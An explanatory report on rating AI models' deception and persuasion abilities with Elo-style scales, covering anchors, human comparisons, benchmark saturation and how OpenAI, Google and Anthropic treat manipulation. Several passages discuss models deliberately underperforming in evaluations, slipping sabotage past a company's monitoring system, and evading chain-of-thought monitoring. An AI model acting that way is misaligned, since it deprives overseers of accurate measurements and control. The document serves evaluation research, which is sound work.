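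A frozen opponent is also easy to train against. If a certain kind of alibi always works on an anchor, a developer could train a model to use it, and the model's rating would rise even if it couldn't fool other opponents. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping some anchors secret.

Organisers have to add stronger anchors while the old ones still win a reasonable share of games. An anchor 200 points behind is still useful, but one 800 points behind almost never wins. Each new set of anchors adds some error. If every link between sets has an independent standard error of 15 points, the comparison between the first set and the tenth has a standard error of 45. More games would reduce that error, but not a systematic one such as a judge's slight bias towards newer models. A bias of 5 points per link would also add up to 45 points by the tenth set.

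## Can a rating be tied to human ability or to a safety threshold?

Researchers can tie a rating to human ability by having people and models play each other or face the same judge, though the result depends heavily on which people take part. Setting a safety threshold also requires finding out how much harm a model with a given rating could do. None of the main safety frameworks published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic uses a pairwise rating as a threshold.

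### Ratings without people

When models play a deception game only against each other, the results show only the differences between their ratings, not how well any of them deceives people. Three models rated 1400, 1500 and 1600 might all be hopeless at fooling people, or they might all fool experts nearly every time. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) makes this criticism of Werewolf Arena, a benchmark in which models play a version of Mafia against each other.

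Once people have ratings on the same scale, a model's lead over them predicts how often it would beat them. There are four main ways to bring people in:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed games | People and models play each other | Slow and expensive |
| Shared judge | One judge compares work by people and models | The judge may favour one style of writing |
| Human percentile | A model's work competes with a sample of human work | The highest possible score is 100 |
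| Existing human scale | Researchers place a model's results among those of rated people | The model may not compete under the same conditions |

Games that include both people and models give the most direct evidence of how a rating relates to human ability. Kao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people and models played Werewolf together, but its players had to speak in turn, which may have helped the models. People may also play differently if they suspect that an opponent is a model.

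### Borrowing a scale from programmers

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its human entrants with a version of Elo. AI companies have reported Codeforces ratings for their models, and *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such ratings are.

A model doesn't have to enter a contest to get a rating. Researchers work out which rank m its solutions would have earned among the n human entrants, then find the rating r that satisfies

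m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

where rᵢ is the rating of entrant i and each term is the chance that this entrant finishes ahead of the model. If 1,000 entrants all have a rating of 1500, then 100th place gives the model a rating of about 1880, 10th place gives 2300 and first place gives 2700. A model that won easily would get the same 2700 as one that just came first. (Strictly, nobody finishes ahead of the winner, so the sum should be zero and the rating infinite. The formula avoids this by setting the sum equal to the rank.)

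Zheng and colleagues ran five models on eight Codeforces contests, two from each of the site's four divisions. Codeforces keeps its full tests secret, so they used a model to generate new ones.

| What changed | Largest change in rating | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 | Qwen3 235B, with its correct solutions submitted first or last |
| Choice of division | 1,122 | DeepSeek v3.1, with 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4 |
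| Repeat run, averaged over eight contests | 349 | MiniMax-M2, with 1832 in one run and 1483 in another |
| Repeat run, one contest | 1,348 | DeepSeek v3.1 |

The order of attempts matters because Codeforces penalises failed attempts that come before a correct one. The 1,348-point change came from a single problem in the hardest division that DeepSeek v3.1 solved in one run but not in another. Under the Elo formula, that gap between two runs of the same model implies odds of more than 2,000 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated run.

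These are the largest changes, and most were smaller. The order of submissions changed DeepSeek v3.1's rating by an average of 17 to 70 points, depending on how many solutions it generated. Kimi K2's averages over three runs stayed within 29 points of each other. A fixed order and more contests would remove much of the noise, and people's ratings also settle only after many contests. The differences between divisions are harder to fix because each division has its own problems and entrants. Some of the 1,122 points may be luck, though, since there were only two contests per division.

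Published ratings have also varied a lot. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and later gave 1,530 for what Zheng and colleagues describe as the same version. If 1,530 is right, anyone who compared the first figure with human programmers' ratings would have overestimated R1 by about 500 points.

To rate deception this way, evaluators would need a large group of people who regularly play one deception game under fixed rules. They would also have to decide what counts as a fair attempt, because a model can draft ten alibis in a few seconds and use the best one, while a human player has to say something straight away.

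### People and models before the same judges

*HEART* (2026) puts people and models on one Bradley-Terry scale for emotional support, which resembles persuasion because success depends on how the words affect a reader. The researchers took 300 conversations in which someone describes a problem such as grief or exhaustion. Sixteen models and three people, drawn from a pool of 12, replied to each one. Judges compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them.

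GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1612, and eight models finished above the entry labelled "Best Human", at 1510. GPT-5's lead of 102 points means it should win 64% of comparisons with that entry. But the replies from the original set of conversations, also written by people, were rated only 1343. That is 167 points below "Best Human", a larger gap than GPT-5's lead. So whether a model is above human level on this scale depends mostly on which humans the researchers choose.

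In *HEART*, human judges comparing replies from models and people preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. If ties count as half-wins, models as a group lead people as a group by only 38 rating points. *HEART* describes its leaderboard in one place as the result of annotators' comparisons and in another as model-based evaluation, so it isn't clear whose preferences the ratings represent. This matters because human judges still placed the models below people on the most demanding conversations.

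Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model, Polaris 4.0, came second. This is a reason for some caution about Polaris's ranking, but it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-5 and people.

The judges were also reading replies to someone else's problem. *HEART* acknowledges that it measures how empathic a reply sounds, and that an awkward reply that states a hard truth might help more. Its ratings therefore can't show whether people would feel better after talking to GPT-5 or be more likely to do what it suggested.

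### Who hides better in Mafia?

Kao and colleagues compared deception by people and models without having them play each other. They ran 35 games of Mafia among ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them as mafia, and took 28 human games from an earlier study of paid online participants. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts with the roles removed and named two suspects in each game. Worse guesses presumably meant that the mafia had hidden their roles better.

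| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing would have done so | 38% | 40% |
| Detector named both | 8% | 13% |
| Average messages per game | 269 | 73 |
| Average words per message | 110 | 6 |

Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than humans in this game, but the sample is too small to support that. The detector read each game again after every day of play, so the percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, many of them longer versions of the same game. Even if every transcript were independent, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points. Counting each game once would raise the standard error to nearly 13. Part of the difference also comes from the number of players, since random guessing does slightly better in the human games. On the fourth day, the detector instead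 did better on GPT-4o's games, though only 17 games lasted that long.

The two sets of games also differ in length, which has little to do with lying. A GPT-4o game averages about 29,500 words and a human game about 430. Kao and colleagues argued that the longer transcripts hadn't overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it saw more days. But later days also contain more votes and deaths, which are useful clues, so accuracy could rise even if the detector handles long texts badly. The difference in length could also make lies harder to detect in the human games, since messages of six words reveal little.

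The most serious problem is that no game mixed models with people. A GPT-4o mafia member played with nine others who wrote just as it did. In a human game it might stand out at once, if only because nobody else would write 110 words at a time. A much better test would mix people and models in the same game, limit message length, and have both try to spot the mafia.

### A percentile among Reddit users

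OpenAI used to compare its models' persuasive writing with that of people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. As OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) explains, the company took posts from the forum along with persuasive replies that people had written. Its models wrote replies to the same posts, and human evaluators graded replies of both kinds from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades and calculated

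percentile = 100 × P(a random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply)

This is a win rate, so the Elo formula can turn it into a rating lead over a random human reply. The older results below come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

| | Percentile | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) | 38 | −85 |
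| o1-mini (September 2024) | 77 | 210 |
| o1 (December 2024) | High 80s | About 350 |
| OpenAI's mark for "clear superhuman performance" | Above 95 | Above 510 |

The name "percentile" is misleading. Suppose everyone on the forum is equally persuasive on average, but each person's replies vary in quality. A model could be slightly more persuasive than all of them, yet win 60% of comparisons and be placed at the 60th percentile. OpenAI says only that readers can "roughly" interpret the figure as a percentile.

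The test also has a ceiling of 100, and its five-point grades probably make the real limit lower. If a tenth of human replies earn a 5, a model that always earned a 5 would beat the other 90% and tie with the rest. Its percentile would be 90, or 95 if ties count as half, so it could never pass OpenAI's mark for superhuman persuasion. Converting the score into Elo points wouldn't help, because the grades don't distinguish between replies that earn a 5.

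Scores showed signs of saturation by the time OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a core risk. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, places GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The company rated both o1 and o3-mini "medium" risk for persuasion, partly because neither outperformed top human writers. A comparison with random replies isn't a good test of whether a model outperforms top writers.

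OpenAI also ran a true pairwise test, in which people chose the more persuasive of two political messages by different models. A version of o1 without safety training won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two were about equally persuasive. The test included no human messages, so it does not show whether either model could persuade as well as a person.

### Fifty wins out of fifty

Even mixed games stop being informative when people never win. Suppose a model plays 50 deception games against people and wins all of them. If its chance of winning each game is p, the chance of this record is p⁵⁰. The lower 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

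p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

which corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.942 / 0.058) ≈ 480 points

The data therefore support a lead of at least about 480 points with 95% confidence. They give no upper limit, because a model with a lead of 1,000 or 5,000 points would also win nearly every time. Longer runs of wins only raise the lower limit:

| Wins without a loss | Lowest plausible chance of winning | Lowest plausible lead |
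|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 183 |
| 50 | 94.2% | 484 |
| 500 | 99.4% | 888 |
| 5,000 | 99.94% | 1,289 |

Winning ten times as many games adds about 400 points. If next year's model also wins 50 out of 50, the games won't show whether it has improved. The calculation also assumes the games are independent. If five people played ten games each, the record might mostly reflect the weaknesses of those five.

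One remedy is to make the game harder for the model until people sometimes win. The organisers could recruit expert players, let people confer in teams or give them a fact-checking tool. This would separate strong models again, but the rating would measure how they perform against these stronger opponents.

Another remedy is to compare the new model with people indirectly, through an older model that people can sometimes beat. If the older model wins 70% of its games against people, its rating is 147 points above theirs. If the new model beats the older one 90% of the time, its rating is another 382 points higher. The new model is then 529 points above people, which implies it should beat them about 95% of the time. This works only if the rating gaps add up, which they wouldn't if the new model relied on a tactic that works against the older model but not against people.

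### How companies treat persuasion

Companies face legal pressure to measure manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always consider. The code also calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each of these risks, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). So far, companies have found it difficult to set such thresholds.

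OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it "entirely unpersuasive".

The subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework describes three tiers of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. This makes some sense for influence campaigns, which leave traces in how people use a model, but OpenAI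 may then learn of a dangerous ability only after the public has access to it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that would reasonably result in severe harm. This definition concerns effects on people, and Google has tested models on people. A Google representative told Axios that the company's new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described a study that randomly assigned people to talk to a model or to a comparison group without AI, then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour. The study measured how well manipulation worked separately from how often the models attempted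 it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

The closest thing to a rating in Anthropic's policy is one of its tests for automated research, which checks whether the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. To apply it, the company needs a scale for comparing a year's progress with that of earlier years. Pairwise ratings could provide such a scale only if a 100-point gain meant the same amount of progress at every level.

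All three companies also mention deception, but they define it by whether the model can escape oversight. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control, for example, includes a model that can reliably evade detection even when someone monitors its written reasoning. The relevant opponent is the company's own monitoring system. Knowing that a model slips sabotage past that system in 5% of attempts would be more useful than knowing its Deception Elo, which depends on many opponents that the company will never use as monitors.

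### What a rating threshold would need

Suppose a company promises to restrict any model with a persuasion rating above 1800. The rating scale has to stay fixed, for example by using frozen anchor models. Otherwise, adding a strong new model could push another model's rating below 1800 and lift its restriction.

The company also needs a reason to choose 1800. It could run trials in which models try to persuade people to give money to a fake charity, with the researchers returning the money afterwards. Suppose models rated 1500, 1600 and 1700 succeed with 2%, 3% and 4% of participants. A straight line through these results predicts 5% at 1800, and the company might decide that 5% is too high.

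But nobody has tested a model at 1800. Success might level off because most of the remaining people would refuse whatever the model said, or it might rise faster than the line implies. Ratings could also go up without people giving more money if developers trained their models to please the contest's judge. The company would have to repeat the trials for each new generation of models, and it could then base the threshold on the trial results instead of the rating.

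Even if ratings were reliably linked to donations, they wouldn't measure severe harm, which OpenAI's governance framework describes with examples such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Ratings also don't account for how many people a persuasive model reaches, who is using it or what safeguards are in place, all of which affect how much harm it does.

Uncertainty also matters, because a model rated 1750 with a standard error of 35 points could well have a true rating above 1800. In practice, companies often act before they are sure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that internal evaluations of its Astra model, together with expert assessments, meant the company could not "rule out" critical hacking abilities. Applying this approach to ratings would mean comparing the threshold with the upper end of the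 confidence interval. A model that had won all its games would then exceed every possible threshold, because its rating has no upper limit.

Ratings would be easier to use for deciding when to run a more expensive test. Google's framework already requires a new assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for its safety, and Google looks for such changes partly with general benchmarks. A company could add a rule requiring a new trial with people for any model that leads the last fully tested one by 100 points in a persuasion contest. This rule would need only the difference between two models in the same contest, so the scale would not have to stay fixed for years. The rule would still miss a model that could persuade people well but refused to try during the contest.

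## Do ratings really have no ceiling, and do they track growth better than benchmarks?

The Elo formula sets no maximum rating, but every contest limits what its results can show, so a rating can stop tracking an ability while models are still improving. Ratings can still separate strong models after a benchmark has saturated, but combining many benchmarks on one scale has the best evidence so far for measuring growth over several years. Existing studies don't show whether ratings would measure growth in deception or persuasion better.

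### What stops a contest from measuring more

Perfect play is one limit on ratings. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so their results can't show which of them is cleverer. Strong chess programs are so close to perfect play that nearly all their games would be draws from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers often start them from lopsided positions. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is perfect play because no opponent can exploit it, but a player who does this wins only as often as it loses and so gets an average rating.

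Luck is another limit, because it lets weaker players win some games however good their opponents become.

Judges can also fail to tell the best competitors apart. If judges find two models' arguments completely convincing, they choose between them at random, and the models end up with the same rating even if one would persuade far more people. This problem gets worse as models improve, so a persuasion rating could level off while models kept getting more persuasive.

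Finally, the rules can favour one side so much that skill hardly matters. If impostors win 95% of games between evenly matched players, each game provides only about a fifth as much information about skill as one with even odds. In Among Us, crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so an impostor that nobody suspects can still lose. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), which introduces a set of 22 social games for language models, measured how far the rules favour each side by having every player move at random.

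*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that ratings in specific games level off at high general capability.

### When chance decides half the games

Suppose a coin toss decides half of all games and the better player wins the other half. Even a perfect player then wins only 75% of games, which corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 points

A lucky streak could suggest more, but in the long run no direct result between the two players can show a lead above 191.

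| Share of games decided by chance | Most that a perfect player can win | Largest lead that direct games can show |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 25% | 87.5% | 338 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |

The table applies equally to a judge who picks at random in that share of comparisons.

A rating list can still contain larger leads. Suppose B beats A in 75% of games, C beats B in 75%, and C would also beat A in 75%. If A and C never meet, the fit puts C 382 points above A and predicts that C would win 90% of their games. If all three pairs play equally often, the fitted lead is about 263 points.

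This can badly distort measurements of growth. In this game, the better player wins 75% of the time no matter how small its advantage. If each new model plays only the one before it, ten small upgrades add about 1,900 points, while one large upgrade of the same total size adds 191. The ratings would then mostly reflect how often companies released models. Real games are less extreme because a player with a bigger advantage usually wins more often, but any game with a lot of luck has some of this problem.

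Organisers can raise the limit by counting a best-of-five match as one result. A player who wins 75% of games wins about 90% of such matches, so the largest possible lead rises from 191 points to 375. But the games are the same, and two perfect players would still be level. A 200-point lead in single games therefore reflects a much larger advantage over the opponent than a 200-point lead in matches.

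### Longer games and different games

Luck evens out more over longer games. He and colleagues rated ten models on 18 competitive games, and the standard deviation of the ratings was 26 points in single-round games, 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 in open-ended ones. We'd expect this if open-ended games left more room for skill to affect the result. But the games also differed in kind, and the fitting method pulls ratings closer together when there are fewer results, so length may not explain the whole difference. The best of the ten models was GPT-5-mini, so the spread also doesn't show how much room is left for today's leading models.

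A wide spread is useful only if the game rewards the right ability, and the rankings varied a lot between types of game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o came first and second overall. In bluffing games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came third and the 27-billion-parameter version came last. The ranking from the two economic games was almost uncorrelated with the overall ranking (0.04), though two games are too few for a reliable ranking.

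The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game in which merchants smuggle goods past a sheriff and may offer a bribe. Qwen searched 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o took the bribe more often. Taking it earned them slightly more gold than a search would have, but the smugglers gained even more, and the player with the most gold wins. Qwen's rating in this game seems to come more from refusing bribes than from skill at spotting lies.

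### Turning a fixed test into Elo ratings

Researchers can calculate Elo ratings from an ordinary benchmark by treating each question as a game between two models. If only one model answers correctly, it wins. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel et al., 2026) did this for 29 models on multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment. A question had no effect on the ratings when both models were right or both were wrong. Fewer than a third of the possible comparisons produced a winner, for a total of 633,252 wins.

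The ratings added very little to the scores, because the two had a correlation of 0.993. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1727 to 1698, looked clear only when each question was counted as a separate observation. The questions came from just 118 maintenance rules, and a model that got one question about a rule right usually got the others right too. When De Silva and colleagues treated each rule as a single observation, they couldn't tell which of the leading models was best.

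This method also keeps the benchmark's ceiling. In the earlier example of two models scoring 198 and 196 out of 200, the higher-scoring one wins four questions and loses two if they miss different ones. That gives it a lead of 120 Elo points with a standard error of about 150, so converting scores to ratings hasn't recovered any lost information. Two models that answer everything correctly tie on every question, so their ratings can't show which is better. The top score on DiagnosticIQ is about 74%, still some way below that ceiling.

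### Models that set each other problems

A contest can get harder without people writing new questions if the models write them. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models took turns writing short programs and asking what each program would output. The model asking the question also supplied nine wrong answers. Running the program gave the right answer, so no judge was needed. Every model answered every question, including its own, and TrueSkill turned the results into ratings.

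Gould and colleagues found that weaker models could reliably rank stronger ones this way, which is encouraging for testing models more capable than the tools used to test them. But models could also write questions that favoured themselves. The models writing questions made little use of information about their rivals' earlier mistakes, so the questions won't necessarily get harder as fast as the models improve. Two models drew if their chances of answering correctly differed by less than 5 percentage points, so questions that all the models found easy didn't help rank them.

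Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, used puzzles that can in principle be as hard as any problem in mathematics. One model writes a small program that returns "true" or "false", and its opponent has to find an input that makes it return "true". The puzzle-setter must also supply a solution. It loses the round if its own solution fails, wins if only its solution works, and draws if both models succeed. Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, which cost about $2,400 in total.

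The solving half of the contest is already close to saturation, although Henniger and Poesia say that this design avoids it. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of its opponents' valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6%. GPT-5.4 still led by 301 points because it was much better at setting puzzles. It won 60% of its rounds as setter, while GPT-5.5 won 38%. The lead is imprecise, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's rating runs from about 1630 to 1960. The contest can therefore separate the best models only while some of them can write puzzles that they can solve and their rivals can't, because otherwise every round is a draw.

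A setter may also raise its rating without reasoning any better. For example, it could multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, a puzzle that is easy to write and extremely hard to solve. Contests like this therefore need rules against such puzzles.

The method requires answers that a computer can check, so it is a poor fit for persuasion. It suits some kinds of deception better. For example, one model could hide a flaw in a program and another could try to find it, with an automatic test to confirm that the flaw is real.

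### Models and questions on one scale

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates questions as well as models. It treats each answer as a game between a model and a question, so a model loses more points for failing an easy question than a hard one. On MMLU, the best model was rated 2159 and the hardest question 2446. The model would need another 287 points for an even chance of answering that question correctly, and 1,085 for a 99% chance.

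Sun and colleagues call the second figure the gap to mastering the task at 99% confidence. But the gap depends on whichever question in the set is hardest. If that question is hard only because its answer key is wrong, a model could master the subject without ever closing the gap.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as a single opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

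score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. If α were the same for every benchmark, this would be the Bradley-Terry formula. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values of C, because other models took both tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

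The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) outlasts any single benchmark, but it needs a supply of new ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls it "saturation-proof", but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would have no ECI until someone wrote harder tests.

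The estimates also become less precise near the top of a benchmark. In a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on one very hard mathematics benchmark gives a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives it only to within 4 points. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

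Epoch AI publishes a separate index for hacking, so the method can work for dangerous capabilities. An index for persuasion would be harder to build, because Dementaviciute and colleagues found that persuasion tests often rank different models highest. Contests could still contribute to such an index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI leaves out Elo-style leaderboards because it needs scores between 0 and 1, but a win rate against a fixed set of opponents falls in that range.

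### Is every 100 points worth the same?

Under the Elo formula, a 100-point gain always multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, but equal gains in rating may not reflect equal gains in ability.

Suppose two models each have to defend a false story under questioning, and the first to contradict itself loses. If both slip on the same question, they carry on. When A contradicts itself in a share a of its answers and B in a share b, A's odds of winning are

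b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))

This fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each tenfold cut in a model's rate of contradictions adds about 400 points, as the table shows.

| Contradictions per answer | Rating | Chance of surviving 1 question | 20 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 90% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 417 | 99% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 818 | 99.9% | 98% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1,218 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 90% |

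The rating alone can't show which gain is more dangerous, because that depends on how many questions a liar has to answer without being caught. The first 400 points make by far the biggest difference over 20 questions, but almost none over 1,000, where the next two gains make a very large difference.

The example also shows an advantage of ratings. A benchmark that asked one question at a time would saturate after the second row, while the contest keeps separating the models because it continues until one of them makes a mistake. But a benchmark could achieve much the same by asking 1,000 questions in a row and scoring the whole story.

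The Token Games shows how differently scores and ratings can change. Henniger and Poesia tested two models at high and low reasoning effort. At low effort, GPT-5.5 solved 89% of valid puzzles, down from 98% at high effort, and its rating fell by 706 points. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 86%, down from 92%, and its rating fell by 235 points. The ratings are noisy and also depend on how well each model sets puzzles, so neither drop is a simple measure of how much reasoning ability the model lost.

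The ECI has a similar problem. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in its FAQ, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. Even the first claim depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. On any one benchmark, the curve makes a rise from 50% to 73% count the same as a rise from 95% to 98%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and put the models in nearly the same order, but with different gaps between them. Either scale is therefore much safer for ranking two models than for claiming that progress has doubled.

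### How the methods compare

| | Fixed benchmark | Contest between models | Models set each other problems | Models and questions on one scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The hardest sound question | Perfect play, luck, the judge or the rules | The hardest problem a model can both write and solve | The hardest questions in the collection |
| Meaning of a unit | One more correct answer | A change in the odds of winning | A change in the odds of winning | A change in expected scores, if they follow the assumed curve |
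| Cost | High to write, low to run | Many games, plus people if they play or judge | About $2,400 for 18 models | Low, if others have already run the tests |
| Drift | None if the questions and scoring stay the same | Opponents, judges and rules can change | Problems change with the models | Values shift when new data arrive |
| Contamination | Models may have seen the questions | Developers can train models against known opponents or judges | Models may recognise a puzzle | Models may have seen some of the questions |
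| Deliberate underperformance | Looks like inability | Looks like inability and raises opponents' ratings | A model's own problems may give it away | Looks like inability |

Of these methods, fixed benchmarks drift the least but are the most vulnerable to contamination. Contests between models drift more and are less vulnerable to contamination, but they don't eliminate it. Henniger and Poesia found that some models solved puzzles by recognising something they had memorised.

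None of the methods handles deliberate underperformance well. A model that loses on purpose looks weak and makes its opponents look stronger than they are. Contests in which models set problems for each other offer one possible check. A model that solves the hard problems it sets but fails easier ones from its rivals may be holding back.

A model can also underperform because nobody has found the right prompt. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten games of Werewolf against itself and write a strategy guide. With the guide in its prompt, its win rate as the werewolves against an ordinary GPT-5-mini rose from 37% to 67%, a gain of about 215 Elo points. A guide it wrote from the rules alone cut the win rate to 18%. Benchmarks depend on prompts too, but a tactical mistake in a contest can affect the whole game. Anyone measuring growth has to put the same effort into prompting each model,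 or they may mistake the effect of a better prompt for an improvement in the model.

### Do ratings track growth better?

Of these scales, the ECI has the best evidence that it tracks growth. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The ECI accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Some correlation was inevitable because newer models tend to do better on everything, but the single benchmarks had the same advantage.

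The experiments on deception and persuasion include no comparable test. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted Deception Elo against release dates, but didn't plot a deception benchmark alongside it. He et al. did compare ratings with benchmarks, but only at one point in time. Among their ten models, ratings in hidden-role games had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.81 with tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.87 to 0.90 with tests of reasoning about what other people believe. So the games and the cheaper benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, but this doesn't show which would better detect growth once the benchmarks saturated.

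A direct comparison for deception could work as follows:

1. Choose twelve models released over about three years whose versions haven't changed. Enter one of them twice under different names, as a check that the measures don't show growth where there is none.
2. Give each model a benchmark score from a fixed set of scenarios in which it tries to mislead the same unchanged listener.
3. Rate each model as a liar in contests against the other models and several anchors.
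4. Measure how often each model succeeds at something that matters in practice, such as getting false claims past people or hidden flaws past a company's monitoring system.
5. Use the eight oldest models to work out how success depends on the benchmark score and on the rating, then predict the results for the four newest before running their trials.

The measure with the smaller prediction error is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used a similar forward test, though not for deception.

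Playing 100 games against each of five anchors would take 6,000 games for the twelve models, not counting games between the models. Trials with people would probably cost more. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15% takes about 700 people per model, or 8,400 in total. Four predictions are also too few to be conclusive, so the researchers would have to repeat the test as new models came out.

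They should also make the same predictions from the ECI and from release dates alone. Almost any measure of ability rises with each generation of models, so a deception rating could appear to track growth in deception only because models were improving in general. The games would be worth running only if the rating predicted success at deception better than those simpler measures did.
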